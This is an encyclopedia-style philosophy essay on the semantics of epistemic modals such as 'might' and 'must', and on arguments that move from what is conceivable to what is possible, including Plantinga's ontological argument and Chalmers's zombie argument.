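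An *epistemic* background consists of what someone knows, and a *circumstantial* background consists of certain facts about the situation. After Ana has looked in the box, the epistemic background includes the fact that the coin landed heads, so "The coin may have landed tails" is false. "The coin could have landed tails" is true because it takes a circumstantial background, which includes facts about the coin and the toss but not the result. If a background contains no propositions, the range includes every possible world, and "possible" then expresses unrestricted metaphysical possibility. Kratzer can therefore distinguish what may be so from what could have been so without giving any word two meanings.

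In later work she added a second background, usually called the *ordering source* (Ju 2022, *A logical theory for conditional weak ontic necessity based on context update*). It ranks the worlds in the range, for instance by how normal they are. The ordering matters mostly for "must" and "should", and the problems below arise with or without it.

### Whose information counts

An epistemic background contains what is known, but it is hard to say whose knowledge matters. Hacking's story of the salvage ship suggests that the speaker's knowledge is not enough. Yalcin's *Epistemic Modals* (2007) lists other candidates, such as the shared knowledge of everyone in the conversation, the knowledge of people nearby, and evidence that the speakers could easily get.

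A case from the philosopher John MacFarlane shows why it is hard to say whose information determines whether a "might" claim is true. Sally has no way of knowing where Joe is, and tells George, "Joe might be in Boston." George then reads an email from Joe saying he is in Berkeley, and answers, "No, he isn't in Boston." If only Sally's information counts, her remark was true, and it is unclear what George is rejecting. If the email counts too, her remark was false, and it is unclear why she was entitled to make it.

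*Contextualists* hold that the speaker's context determines whose information counts. *Relativists*, including MacFarlane and Andy Egan, hold that it depends on who is assessing the remark, so Sally's remark can be true as she assesses it and false as George assesses it. Much of their case rests on the claim that ordinary people judge a "might" sentence by what they themselves know, even if they know more than the speaker did.

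In *Epistemic modals and context*, Knobe and Yalcin (2014) tested this claim in four online experiments. In the first three, a gangster called Fat Tony fakes his death and watches two experts discuss the evidence on television. Expert A says that Fat Tony is dead, and Expert B says that he might be dead. The participants knew that he was alive. If the relativists' claim is correct, participants should have called both remarks false. The fourth experiment used MacFarlane's story, and in one version Sally said outright that Joe was in Boston. Each participant rated one statement from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree").

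| Experiment | Participants | Statement to rate | Result for the "might" remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | The expert's remark is true, or it is false | More agreement with "true" than with "false" (*p* < .001) |
| 2 | 123 | Fat Tony's own verdict that the remark is true, or that it is false | More agreement with "true" than with "false" (*p* = .01) |
| 3 | 82 | The expert was right to say "I was wrong" when Fat Tony turned out to be alive | Intermediate agreement, and less than for Expert A (*p* < .001) |
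| 4 | 159 | Sally's remark is false, or it would be appropriate for her to take it back | More agreement with taking it back than with "false" (*p* < .001) |

(The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work.)

The fourth experiment is the most informative. When Sally said that Joe was in Boston, participants agreed about equally that her remark was false and that she should take it back (*p* = .84). When she said only that he might be, they still thought she should take it back, but were much less willing to call it false. This result undermines the relativist view that retracting a remark is a sign that the speaker now thinks it was false. Knobe and Yalcin suggest that in taking back her remark, Sally indicates that she no longer wants the conversation to proceed as if Joe might be in Boston. People can also take back commands and questions,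 which are neither true nor false.

*Epistemic Modal Disagreement* (2015) reports two studies that asked directly whether the speakers disagree, and these also went against the relativists' predictions. Beddor and Egan later ran experiments that they take to support relativism. A relativist can also accept the original results by denying that people always judge a remark by everything they know. Someone rating Expert B may set aside what the story has told her and consider only the evidence the experts had. The original experiments therefore remove one argument for relativism, which is all that Knobe and Yalcin claim.

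### Epistemic contradictions

The sentence "It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds contradictory even after we settle whose information counts, and the standard clause does not explain why.

A contextualist may compare the "might" sentence with "It is raining and I don't know that it is raining", an example of Moore's paradox. Nobody can sensibly assert this sentence either, but what it describes is possible, since it often rains without my knowing. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as knowing it, and here the speaker goes on to deny that she does. If "it might not be raining" means roughly "for all I know, it is not raining", the same explanation should work for the "might" sentence.

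Yalcin tests both sentences in positions where they are not asserted. "Suppose it is raining and I don't know it" is a reasonable request, but "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" is barely intelligible. The same contrast appears after "if". A conditional that begins "If it is raining and I don't know it" can end in many sensible ways, but no ending makes sense of one that begins "If it is raining and it might not be raining". Yalcin calls conjunctions of this second kind *epistemic contradictions*. In *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals*, Holliday and Mandelkern (2022) give further examples without "suppose" or "if". "Someone is the winner and for all I know isn't the winner" makes sense, but "Someone is the winner and might not be the winner" does not.

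"It is raining and it might not have been" is fine, however, and so is "Suppose it is raining and it might not have been". The word "have" makes the possibility concern an earlier time, when the weather could still have developed differently. The contrast with the bad sentence, "It is raining and it might not be raining", is awkward for Kratzer's account, on which both sentences require rain at the world of evaluation and no rain at some world in a range. If their backgrounds are the only relevant difference, both should describe something coherent.

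In the coin model, before Ana opens the box, "The coin landed heads" is true at *h*. "It may not have landed heads" is also true at *h*, because *h* epistemically reaches *t*, where the coin did not land heads. By the ordinary clause for "and", "The coin landed heads and it may not have landed heads" is true at *h*. The result is the same whether *h* and *t* are possible worlds or scenarios, so adding more points, as the last two sections did in different ways, cannot prevent it.

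An obvious response is to stipulate that epistemic contradictions are true nowhere. In classical logic this has an absurd consequence.

1. Suppose that "It is raining and it might not be raining" is true at no point.
2. Take any point where "It might not be raining" is true. By step 1, "It is raining" is not true there.
3. In classical logic, if a sentence is not true at a point, its negation is. So "It is not raining" is true there.
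4. Therefore "It might not be raining" entails "It is not raining".

Nobody accepts step 4. By the same reasoning, "It might be raining" would entail "It is raining", so it would be contradictory to say that it might be raining and might not be. The two halves of an epistemic contradiction seem to need to be incompatible, to explain why nobody can suppose them together, but also compatible, to avoid one entailing the negation of the other.

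Belief reports raise another problem for the standard clause. Yalcin's dog Fido hears a noise and leaves the room, and Yalcin explains, "Fido thinks there might be an intruder downstairs." If "might" describes someone's state of mind, this sentence attributes to Fido a belief about his own beliefs. But surely the sentence can be true even if Fido has no such beliefs, as long as nothing he believes rules out an intruder.

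### Veltman's update test

The logician Frank Veltman proposed, most influentially in "Defaults in Update Semantics" (1996), that the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to a body of information. We can represent the information as the set of points it leaves open. The rules, in a simple version, are these:

- A simple sentence removes the points where it is false.
- "Might *p*" is a test. If some point would survive an update with *p*, the set stays as it is. Otherwise the result is the empty set, which represents a breakdown.
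- "*p* and *q*" applies *p* first and then applies *q* to the result.
- "Not *p*" removes the points that would survive an update with *p*.

Ana's information before she looks is the set {*h*, *t*}. When we update this set with "It is heads and it might be tails", the first half removes *t* and leaves {*h*}. Since {*h*} contains no point with tails, the second half reduces it to the empty set. Any starting set would give the same result. If supposing something means updating a temporary body of information, this also explains why nobody can suppose an epistemic contradiction. Yet "It might be tails" does not entail "It is tails", because updating {*h*, *t*} with "It might be tails" leaves *h* in the set.

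The order of the two halves matters. With "It might be tails and it is heads", the set {*h*, *t*} passes the test in the first half, and the second half then reduces it to {*h*}. This suits someone who says the first half, looks in the box and then says the second. But Holliday and Mandelkern think that "It might be raining, but it isn't" is just as bad as the reverse order when the speaker learns nothing in between. Veltman's followers can answer that updating with the whole sentence changes every non-empty set, so nobody could already accept it. This explains why nobody should assert the sentence, but not why it is hard to suppose, unless supposing also requires a set that the sentence leaves unchanged.

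The test also changes logic more than the examples require. Let *S* be "It might be tails and it is heads". Updating {*h*, *t*} with *S* leaves {*h*}. Updating {*h*} with "not *S*" then removes any points that would survive an update of {*h*} with *S*. None would, because {*h*} fails the test for tails, so {*h*} remains. Updating {*h*, *t*} with "*S* and not *S*" therefore leaves {*h*}, although a sentence of that form should leave nothing. Holliday and Mandelkern know of no evidence from ordinary speech that the law of non-contradiction fails in this way.

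Interest in the approach has continued despite these problems. In a handbook chapter, Mandelkern (2025) argues for a dynamic, update-based treatment of epistemic modals and then discusses the drawbacks of the classic version. Most of the chapter comes from his 2024 book, which develops an alternative.

### Yalcin's information states

Yalcin keeps the idea that "might" concerns a whole set of points, but returns to truth conditions. He evaluates each sentence relative to a point *w* and a set of points *s*, which he calls an *information state*. For a simple sentence only *w* matters, and "not" and "and" work as usual. The new clause is for "might":

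- "Might *p*" is true at (*w*, *s*) if and only if *p* is true at (*v*, *s*) for some *v* in *s*.

On the standard account, the facts at *w* determine which worlds "might" ranges over, because those facts include what people know. Here *s* is independent of *w*, so "might *p*" does not describe anybody's knowledge at *w*.

A state *s* *accepts* a sentence if the sentence is true at (*w*, *s*) for every *w* in *s*. "Ana supposes that *p*" is true when the set of points compatible with what she supposes accepts *p*. To suppose that a coin is heads and might be tails, she would need a set where every point has heads and some point has tails, and there is no such set. But she can suppose that the coin is heads and she does not know it, because there can be a set where, at every point, the coin landed heads and she has not looked.

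If "thinks" works in the same way, "Fido thinks there might be an intruder" is true when there is an intruder at some point compatible with Fido's beliefs. This would not require Fido to have beliefs about himself. A similar rule covers "if". A conditional is true when its main clause is true throughout the largest non-empty part of *s* that accepts the "if" clause. When the "if" clause is an epistemic contradiction, no non-empty part accepts it, so the conditional is never true.

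This account can preserve some of the unity Kratzer wanted. "Might" and "could have" can both still mean "at some point in a range", as long as the range comes from *s* for "might" and from the circumstances at *w* for "could have".

"It is heads and it might be tails" is still true at some pairs, such as *h* with {*h*, *t*}. Yalcin therefore defines a second notion of logical consequence, on which a conclusion follows if every state that accepts the premises also accepts the conclusion. Epistemic contradictions are contradictory in this sense, because no non-empty state accepts them. But "It might not be heads" does not entail "It is not heads", since {*h*, *t*} accepts the first and not the second. The classical argument fails at step 3, because a state can fail to accept a sentence without accepting its negation.

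*Contraposition*, the rule that if *p* entails *q*, then "not *q*" entails "not *p*", also fails. A state that accepts "It is not raining" also accepts "It is not the case that it might be raining". By contraposition, "It might be raining" would entail "It is raining", which it does not. In *An Acceptance Semantics for Stable Modal Knowledge*, Hawke (2023) adapts an example of Yalcin's to give an independent reason to doubt the rule. An urn contains 40 big marbles, of which 30 are red, and 60 small ones, of which 10 are red. Somebody draws one at random and hides it under a cup. If the marble is big, it is likely to be red. Without that supposition, it is not likely to be red, because only 40 of the 100 marbles are. But it would be rash to conclude, as contraposition would allow, that the marble is not big.

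Holliday and Mandelkern object that Yalcin's account does not cover enough cases. "Either it is heads and it might be tails, or it is tails and it might be heads" sounds as bad as its two halves. But on Yalcin's account, {*h*, *t*} accepts it, because the first half is true at *h* and the second at *t*, so Ana could properly say it before she looks in the box.

Holliday and Mandelkern also argue that we need a logic of truth in addition to Yalcin's logic of acceptance. Every state that accepts "It is heads" accepts "It must be heads", so the second follows from the first in Yalcin's sense. But before anyone looks at the coin, the probability that it landed heads is about 1/2, while the probability that it must have landed heads is close to 0. If an inference always preserves truth, its conclusion cannot be less probable than its premise, so this inference does not always preserve truth.

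Belief is also a problem, because if "believes" works like "supposes", nobody can believe that *p* while also believing that *p* might be false. *Believing Epistemic Contradictions* describes Ari, a burglar who believes that a house is empty but also believes there is some possibility that someone is still inside. She seems cautious rather than confused. But "Ari believes that the house is empty and might not be" still sounds odd, so a good theory has to allow her state of mind and explain why this description of it sounds wrong. Perhaps people can believe something without ruling out every alternative. That would be a reason to change Yalcin's clause for belief and keep his clause for "might".

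### Holliday and Mandelkern's orthologic

Holliday and Mandelkern want epistemic contradictions to be true nowhere, so that they behave like ordinary contradictions inside any larger sentence. They therefore have to block step 3 of the classical argument at the level of truth. They do this with points that leave some questions open. In *Compatibility, compossibility, and epistemic modality*, Holliday and Mandelkern call such points *possibilities*, and add a relation of *compatibility* between them. Every possibility is compatible with itself, and if *x* is compatible with *y*, then *y* is compatible with *x*. The main clauses are these:

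- "Not *p*" is true at *x* if and only if *p* is true at no possibility compatible with *x*.
- "Must *p*" is true at *x* if and only if *p* is true at every possibility that *x* epistemically reaches.
- "Might *p*" means "not must not *p*".
- "*p* or *q*" means "not both not *p* and not *q*".

They illustrate the clauses with five possibilities. We can picture these in a row, numbered 1 to 5, each compatible with itself and its immediate neighbours. In the coin example, "It is heads" is true at 1 and 2. The epistemic relation makes "It must be heads" true only at 1 and "It must not be heads" true only at 5.

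| Possibility | It is heads | It is not heads | It might be heads | It might not be heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | – | True | – |
| 2 | True | – | True | – |
| 3 | – | – | True | True |
| 4 | – | True | – | True |
| 5 | – | True | – | True |

A dash means the sentence is not true at that possibility. Possibility 3 represents Ana's ignorance. "It is heads" is not true there. "It is not heads" is not true there either, because 3 is compatible with 2, where it is heads. "It might not be heads" is true at 3 because no possibility compatible with 3 makes "It must be heads" true.

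No row has "True" under both "It is heads" and "It might not be heads", so the epistemic contradiction is true nowhere. But "It might not be heads" does not entail "It is not heads", because at 3 the first is true and the second is not. "It is heads" is true at the neighbouring possibility 2, which is compatible with 3, so two sentences that are never true together can still be true at compatible possibilities. In classical possible-worlds semantics, by contrast, two sentences that are never true at the same world always rule each other out.

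A general requirement rules out the truth of "*p* and it might be that not *p*" at any possibility, not just those in the example. For every possibility *x*, there must be a possibility *y* such that if a sentence *A* is true at *x*, "It must be that *A*" is true at *y*. The idea is that each possibility could be all the information somebody has. Suppose that "*p* and it might be that not *p*" were true at *x*. Then "It must be that *p*" and "It must be that it might be that not *p*" would both be true at some *y*. Since whatever must be so is so, "It might be that not *p*" would also be true at *y*, which contradicts "It must be that *p*".

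This account gives up the law of *distributivity*, by which "*A*, and either *B* or *C*" entails "Either *A* and *B*, or *A* and *C*". Let *A* be "It might be heads and it might not be", *B* be "It is heads", and *C* be "It is not heads".

1. *A* is true at 3, as the table shows.
2. "*B* or *C*" is also true at 3. It means "not both not *B* and not *C*", and here "not *B* and not *C*" amounts to "It is not heads and it is heads", which is true nowhere.
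3. So "*A*, and either *B* or *C*" is true at 3.
4. "*A* and *B*" is true nowhere, because it includes "It might not be heads" and "It is heads". "*A* and *C*" is true nowhere either, because it includes "It might be heads" and "It is not heads".
5. The negations of "*A* and *B*" and "*A* and *C*" are therefore true everywhere, so "Either *A* and *B*, or *A* and *C*" is true nowhere.

Distributivity seems to fail in English too. "It might be heads and it might not be, and either it is heads or it isn't" is an acceptable, if long-winded, way to admit ignorance. But distributivity would let us infer from it the bad disjunction that Yalcin's account permits. Similarly, when the organisers of a lottery have drawn the winning tickets but not announced them, it is true of every ticket that it might not be a winner. We also know that some ticket is a winner, but we cannot conclude that some winning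 ticket might not be a winning ticket.

A weaker logic is a serious drawback, but Holliday and Mandelkern limit what is lost. Their logic keeps excluded middle and non-contradiction. If the models meet a further condition, it also keeps all classical reasoning about sentences at the same *epistemic level*, such as sentences without modal words, or sentences in which every part has exactly one layer of "might" or "must". Classical reasoning can then fail only when an argument mixes levels, as an epistemic contradiction does. Holliday and Mandelkern also show how to construct possibilities from an ordinary model whose points are possible worlds, so anyone who accepts possible worlds can construct them.

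### A pragmatic defence

Other philosophers keep classical logic and the standard clause, and explain the examples by how speakers use and understand "might". Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne explain Yalcin's examples while still treating "might" sentences as about what some person or group knows.

A defence of this kind can start from the way context narrows other quantifiers. Someone who tells a friend at a party that everyone has arrived means everyone on the guest list. If "might" is also a quantifier, context can narrow its range too, and a supposition is an obvious way to narrow it. Once a speaker has said "Suppose it is raining", people consider only points where it is raining. If she adds "and it might not be raining", the addition is false because the range includes no point where it is not raining. "I don't know it" is different because it is about the speaker's knowledge, and supposing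 that it is raining does not give her that knowledge. "It might not have been raining" is also different because it concerns what the circumstances once left open.

This explanation avoids the classical argument without changing the logic. "It is raining and it might not be raining" is false at every point only if the range of "might" excludes points without rain. The range is wider when somebody says "It might not be raining" on its own. No single range makes the conjunction contradictory and its second half true, so nothing absurd follows. The explanation also covers the bad disjunction about the coin, as long as each half narrows the range for its own "might".

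It is hard to explain why the range has to narrow. Hearers usually choose a range that makes sense of what the speaker says. If a nurse says "Everyone on the ward is asleep, and I'm watching them", nobody takes "everyone" to include the nurse. On the standard account, "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" also has a sensible interpretation, that it is raining and somebody's information leaves open that it is not, but hearers do not seem able to find it. A defender of the account could say that a convention of English forces the range to narrow. But this convention would be part of the meaning of "might", so the standard clause would be incomplete.

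The linguist Craige Roberts defends a Kratzer-style account by arguing that the speaker's evidence is often not the main point of a "might" sentence, much as "I think" is not the main point of "Joe is in Boston, I think". George's "No, he isn't" is then about where Joe is, not about Sally's evidence. Roberts argues that the account removes the supposed evidence for relativism and helps explain epistemic contradictions.

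Hawke presents a harder case for those who want to keep classical logic. A diner whose companion has a severe shellfish allergy asks about the soup. Smith, the waiter, says that it might contain shellfish and goes to ask Jones, the chef, who always knows what is in it. "Ann knows that it isn't raining, so it can't be raining" seems like good reasoning, whoever Ann is. Similarly, if Jones knows that the soup has no shellfish, then it can't contain any. By contraposition, since the soup might contain shellfish, Jones does not know that it has none. But she knows whether it does, so she must know that it does. The diner can apparently infer that the soup contains shellfish just from Smith's statement that it might.

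Hawke blames contraposition, but a contextualist can instead blame a change of background, since "can't" depends on what Jones knows and "might" on what Smith and the diner know. This diagnosis seems natural for the soup, and Hawke agrees that we should take the strategy seriously. But he warns that if we let the background change whenever an argument would otherwise go wrong, we no longer explain anything. Contextualists therefore need to be able to state when the background changes without first checking which inferences sound bad.

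## Arguments that move from what is conceivable to what is possible

The objection from equivocation also alleges that the background changes partway through an argument. Philosophers sometimes defend the premise that something is possible on the grounds that nobody can rule it out, then draw conclusions from it about what could have been the case. Critics have raised this objection to an argument for the existence of God and an argument that consciousness is not physical.

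### Plantinga's argument for God

An *ontological argument* tries to establish by reason alone that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* traces the first one to Anselm of Canterbury in the eleventh century. Leibniz thought that Descartes's version left a gap, because Descartes had not shown that a perfect being is possible. In the version that the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga published in 1974, almost everything depends on that possibility. As *Modal Ontological Arguments* explains, Plantinga calls a being *maximally great* if it exists necessarily and is essentially omnipotent, omniscient and morally perfect. Let *G* be "A maximally great being exists". The argument then runs as follows:

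1. It is possible that *G*.
2. Necessarily, if *G*, then it is necessary that *G*.
3. So it is possible that it is necessary that *G*.
4. So it is necessary that *G*.
5. So *G*.

Premise 2 is true by definition. The step from 3 to 4 is surprising but valid in S5, where accessibility is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Suppose 3 is true at the actual world *a*. Then *a* reaches some world *v* where *G* is necessary. Let *u* be any world that *a* reaches. By symmetry *v* reaches *a*, so by transitivity *v* also reaches *u*, and *G* is true at *u*. Since *u* could be any world that *a* reaches, *G* is necessary at *a*. The weaker conclusion that *G* is true at *a* follows without transitivity, because *v* reaches *a* by symmetry alone.

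Anyone who accepts S5 for metaphysical possibility but rejects the conclusion must therefore reject premise 1. This is hard to do if the premise seems to mean only that there may be a God. In the blog post *A simple ontological argument for Atheism*, Gregory Lewis argues that the premise seems obvious because people understand it epistemically, and that this does not make it true as a metaphysical claim.

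A model with two points, *g* and *n*, shows why the difference between epistemic and metaphysical possibility matters. *G*, the claim that a maximally great being exists, is true at *g* and false at *n*. By definition, such a being exists at every possible world or at none, so each point metaphysically reaches only itself. An agnostic cannot tell which point represents her actual situation, so each point epistemically reaches both. Suppose she is at *n*. "For all she knows, it is necessary that *G*" is true there, because *n* epistemically reaches *g*, where *G* is necessary, yet *G* is false at *n*. Both relations are reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so S5 is not the source of the problem. The necessity of *G* at *g* would make *G* true at *n* only if *g* metaphysically reached *n*, which it does not.

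In October 2026, for example, it was epistemically possible that the Riemann hypothesis was necessarily false, but the proof released the next month showed that it is true.

Reading "necessary" epistemically as well does not help. Premise 2 would then imply that if there is a maximally great being, the agnostic knows that one exists. She can hardly accept this, since she thinks there may be a God she does not know about.

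### The opposite premise

The agnostic can also say "There may be no maximally great being", and her ignorance supports this just as well. If we treat it as a metaphysical claim, we get an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose *G* is possibly false, so that it is false at some accessible world. In S5, if *G* were true at any accessible world, it would be true at all of them. So *G* is true at none, and a maximally great being is impossible.

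The two arguments share premise 2, so their first premises cannot both be true. *Modal Ontological Arguments* calls this the symmetry problem. Unless there is a reason to prefer one first premise to the other, Plantinga's argument gives an undecided person no reason to believe in God.

The arguments for God and for atheism are not perfectly symmetric. In a blog post, Pruss (2018) notes that the argument for God needs a special axiom of modal logic, the one that corresponds to symmetric accessibility, while the argument for atheism needs almost no modal logic. If *G* is possibly false, it is not necessary. But if *G* were true, it would be necessary, so *G* is false. Fritz, Lo and Schmid argue that the atheistic argument is more compelling, partly because it needs only a weaker logic (abstract reproduced in exapologist 2025, *Fantastic New Modal Argument for Atheism*). Pruss is less sure,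 because an argument whose conclusion follows so directly from its premise is easier to accuse of begging the question. This difference in logic matters little to people who already accept S5.

### Other support for the premise

Plantinga himself uses "possible" in the metaphysical sense throughout, so he does not equivocate. He holds that it is rational to accept the premise and therefore rational to accept the conclusion, but he does not claim to have proved that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people who think belief in God is irrational will also think it irrational to accept the premise.

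To do better, a defender needs evidence for premise 1 that goes beyond ignorance. Leibniz argued that perfections have no parts to analyse, so nobody can demonstrate that they conflict, and a single being can therefore have them all. This infers that something is possible because nobody can refute it, so it seems to be an early case of the inference that critics object to. He also argued that we may presume any being possible until someone proves otherwise. But then we could also presume that there could be a being who knows that there is no God. Nobody can know something false, so if such a being is possible, it is also possible that there is no God. *Modal Ontological Arguments* credits this example to Peter van Inwagen.

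In 2001 Pruss offered a different kind of argument that a maximally great being is possible. It relies on a principle, named after the Indian philosopher Śaṃkara, that whatever someone seems to perceive is possible, even if the experience is an illusion. Mystics have seemed to perceive a maximally great being, so the principle implies that such a being is possible. One objection is that people dream of flying at will, which humans may be essentially unable to do. Yujin Nagasawa objects more specifically that no mystic could distinguish a being that exists in every possible world from one that is missing from a single remote world.

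James Henry Collin instead attacks the opposite premise. Kripke's examples show that something can seem possible when it isn't, so perhaps the apparent possibility that there is no God is no more reliable than the apparent possibility that water is not H₂O. In *Symmetry's revenge*, Schmid replies that similar examples undercut the original premise equally.

These proposals have serious problems, but most of them avoid the equivocation. Pruss's principle, for example, is about what could have been the case, and if it were true it would give the argument the premise it needs.

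The slide in Plantinga's argument comes from the English word "possible", not from possible-worlds semantics. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Modal Ontological Arguments for the Existence of God* (2021) warns that "possibly" can be misleading here. The semantics helps expose the slide, because anyone who writes down the model has to say which relation each modal word uses.

### When conceiving is evidence

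One could also argue that God is possible because we can conceive of God. Whether this is evidence depends on what "conceive" means. Stephen Yablo proposed a demanding standard in "Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?" As *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* states it, a person is justified in judging that *p* is possible if she can imagine a world that she takes to verify *p*.

Yablo's standard requires more than being unable to rule *p* out. In October 2026 a mathematician could not rule out that the Riemann hypothesis was false, but she probably could not imagine a world that she would take to make it false. She could imagine a journal announcing that someone had found a zero in the wrong place. But journals make mistakes, so that world would contain evidence against the hypothesis without necessarily making it false. By Yablo's standard, her ignorance gave her no reason to think that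 the hypothesis could have been false.

Evidence of this kind can still mislead. The ancient astronomer could imagine a world that she took to contain Hesperus without Phosphorus, because she did not know that they were one planet. Van Inwagen objects more generally that we cannot describe far-fetched situations in enough detail to meet Yablo's standard. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of the standard against him and points out that his argument would also threaten ordinary judgments about what is possible.

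Van Inwagen's doubt seems justified in the case of a maximally great being. We can easily imagine a wise and powerful being who makes the stars, but *G* is true at a world only if that being also exists at every other possible world, and nothing in the imagined scene shows that it does. The atheist has a similar difficulty. *Modal Ontological Arguments* suggests imagining a world that contains only an endless ocean of pink shrimp. This seems easier, but if God exists necessarily, there is no such world, and anyone who imagines the shrimp has merely omitted God from the scene.

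### Kripke on pain

*Physicalism* is, roughly, the view that the physical facts settle all the others, including the facts about consciousness. Some physicalists say that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Near the end of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argues that identifying pain with a brain state raises a problem that identifying water with H₂O does not.

"Pain" and "C-fibre firing" seem to be rigid designators, so if pain is C-fibre firing, it is necessarily C-fibre firing. Yet it seems that either could have occurred without the other. A physicalist has to say that this apparent possibility is an illusion, as Kripke says of the apparent possibility that water is not H₂O. We can explain the illusion about water by saying that some other liquid could have looked and felt like water. The corresponding explanation for pain would need a possible situation where something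 feels exactly like pain but isn't pain.

There seems to be no such situation, because whatever feels like pain is pain. In *Kripke on Modality*, Burgess says that one planet can look like two, but nothing can feel like pain without being pain, since pain is itself a feeling.

Kripke asks physicalists to explain an appearance of contingency, and claims that the one explanation known to work elsewhere fails here. They could answer him by finding another explanation. His argument does not assume that whatever is conceivable is possible.

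### The zombie argument

Chalmers's argument relies more heavily on conceivability. A *zombie*, in the philosophical sense, is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no consciousness at all. Let *P* be a complete description of the world in the terms of fundamental physics, and let *Q* be "Someone is conscious". In Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, the simplest version has three premises:

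1. It is conceivable that *P* is true and *Q* is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.

Kripke's image of creation explains premise 3. If there could have been a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness, then God still had work to do after fixing the physical facts. The argument would work even without zombies, as long as a physical duplicate of someone could see a slightly different shade at the edge of her visual field.

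Critics suspect equivocation in premise 2. "Conceivable" is an epistemic word, and a claim is conceivable here roughly if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. "Water is not H₂O" is conceivable in this sense, but not metaphysically possible.

Chalmers agrees that premise 2 is inadequate as stated. First, he requires *ideal* conceivability, which amounts to deep epistemic possibility, so mathematical falsehoods that nobody has refuted yet do not count as conceivable. Second, he replaces metaphysical possibility in the premise with a weaker condition, that for anything ideally conceivable, some centred world, considered as actual, *verifies* it. The XYZ world verifies "Water is not H₂O", so this example is no longer a counterexample.

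But physicalism concerns what could have been the case, and for this we need a world that *satisfies* the claim, where it is true when we consider the world as counterfactual. The revised argument therefore includes a further step:

1. It is conceivable that *P* is true and *Q* is false.
2. If this is conceivable, some world verifies "*P* and not *Q*".
3. If some world verifies "*P* and not *Q*", then either some world satisfies it or Russellian monism is true.
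4. If some world satisfies it, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The case for step 3 begins with consciousness. As Kripke argued, whatever feels like consciousness is consciousness, so *Q* should have the same truth value at a world whether we consider the world as actual or as counterfactual. The physical words in *P* may not work this way. Perhaps "mass" stands for whatever property actually resists acceleration and attracts other masses. In the world that verifies "*P* and not *Q*", a different property, "schmass", might have that role. The world would then verify *P* but not satisfy it, because it would contain no real mass. A physicalist could say that zombies exist only in worlds with imitations of mass and charge.

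In that case, consciousness would depend on what mass and charge are in themselves, not only on what they do. This is *Russellian monism*, named after Bertrand Russell, who thought that physics tells us only about the relations and effects of physical things. Chalmers is willing to call it a form of physicalism, but says that many physicalists would not want to accept it.

Schroer doubts that our concepts of experience have the same intension in both dimensions, as the case for step 3 seems to require. Chalmers thinks the argument survives even if the two intensions differ. Suppose that "pain" worked like "water" and picked out a physical state by some further property. The zombie world would then match ours physically but lack the property by which we pick out pain, so that property would not be physical. The only way to avoid this conclusion would again be a form of Russellian monism.

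Chalmers's version therefore does not equivocate between what might be and what might have been. Step 3 states the move from one to the other as an explicit premise, which opponents can examine. The main dispute is now over step 2.

### Strong necessities

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible in any sense. They therefore have to treat "If *P*, then *Q*" differently from "Water is H₂O", as the last row of this table shows.

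| Claim | Can reasoning alone rule it out? | Does some world verify it? | Does some world satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Water is not H₂O | No | Yes | No |
| *P* and not *Q*, according to Chalmers | No | Yes | Yes, unless Russellian monism is true |
| *P* and not *Q*, according to these physicalists | No | No | No |

Chalmers calls a truth a *strong necessity* if it is necessary, a posteriori, and true in every world considered as actual. For these physicalists, "If *P*, then *Q*" is a strong necessity. They accept that there is a zombie scenario, because reasoning does not rule one out, but they hold that it corresponds to no possible world. They thus use the objection from missing worlds to defend physicalism.

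Chalmers first argues that there are no clear examples of strong necessities. Some philosophers propose "Cicero is Tully", since many people know nothing that would distinguish the two names. Chalmers replies that there is a possible world where the chains of use behind the names lead back to two different men, and that if we found ourselves in that world, we would say that Cicero was not Tully. A God who exists necessarily but whose existence cannot be established by reasoning would be a real example, but Chalmers sees no good reason to believe in one. He considers the Continuum Hypothesis one of the harder cases, but it is not clear that it has a definite truth value, or that an ideal reasoner could not settle it.

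He adds that such examples might not help physicalists anyway. If God existed necessarily, the physical facts would necessitate God's existence, since everything necessitates a necessary truth, but nobody would conclude that God is physical. Likewise, if brains necessitated consciousness, consciousness could still be over and above the physical.

His second complaint is that strong necessities would be inexplicable. We would have to accept them as basic, as we do the fundamental laws of nature. But he thinks that basic laws known from experience are laws of nature and could have been different.

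Chalmers's third and most general argument is that we don't need a second space of worlds. Even if the actual laws of nature were metaphysically necessary, scientists would still compare hypotheses about other laws and reason about what would follow from them, so we would need points where those hypotheses are true. Chalmers thinks that this wider space, together with the two ways of evaluating a sentence, also explains all of Kripke's examples. He argues that a narrower space of metaphysically possible worlds would explain nothing more. He asks why it shouldn't contain just one world, or thirty-seven, and he thinks it would be a mystery how anyone could know what was in it.

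Sepetyi (2017), in *The Conceivability-to-Possibility Entailment*, objects that step 2 is a disguised tautology if "conceivable" means that there is no a priori contradiction and a possible world is just one whose description involves no a priori contradiction. Chalmers replied by email that the definition of ideal conceivability is not circular, because it is stated only in terms of what is a priori. This answers the charge against that definition, but it does not settle what a possible world is. If a world is just a coherent description, step 2 holds, but physicalists can ask why a coherent description of zombies should show that physicalism is false. Step 2 needs Chalmers's general argument if a world is more than that.

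### Physicalist replies

Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin try to explain why zombies seem possible even though, in their view, they are not. They suggest that we think about brains and experiences with separate mental faculties, so we can always imagine one without the other, even if they are the same thing. Chalmers answers that we also think about colours and shapes in separate ways, which may explain why we can imagine red squares, but nobody infers that red squares are impossible. Hill and McLaughlin explain only why zombies seem possible, whereas Kripke's account of water explained both why something seems possible and how it can nevertheless be impossible.

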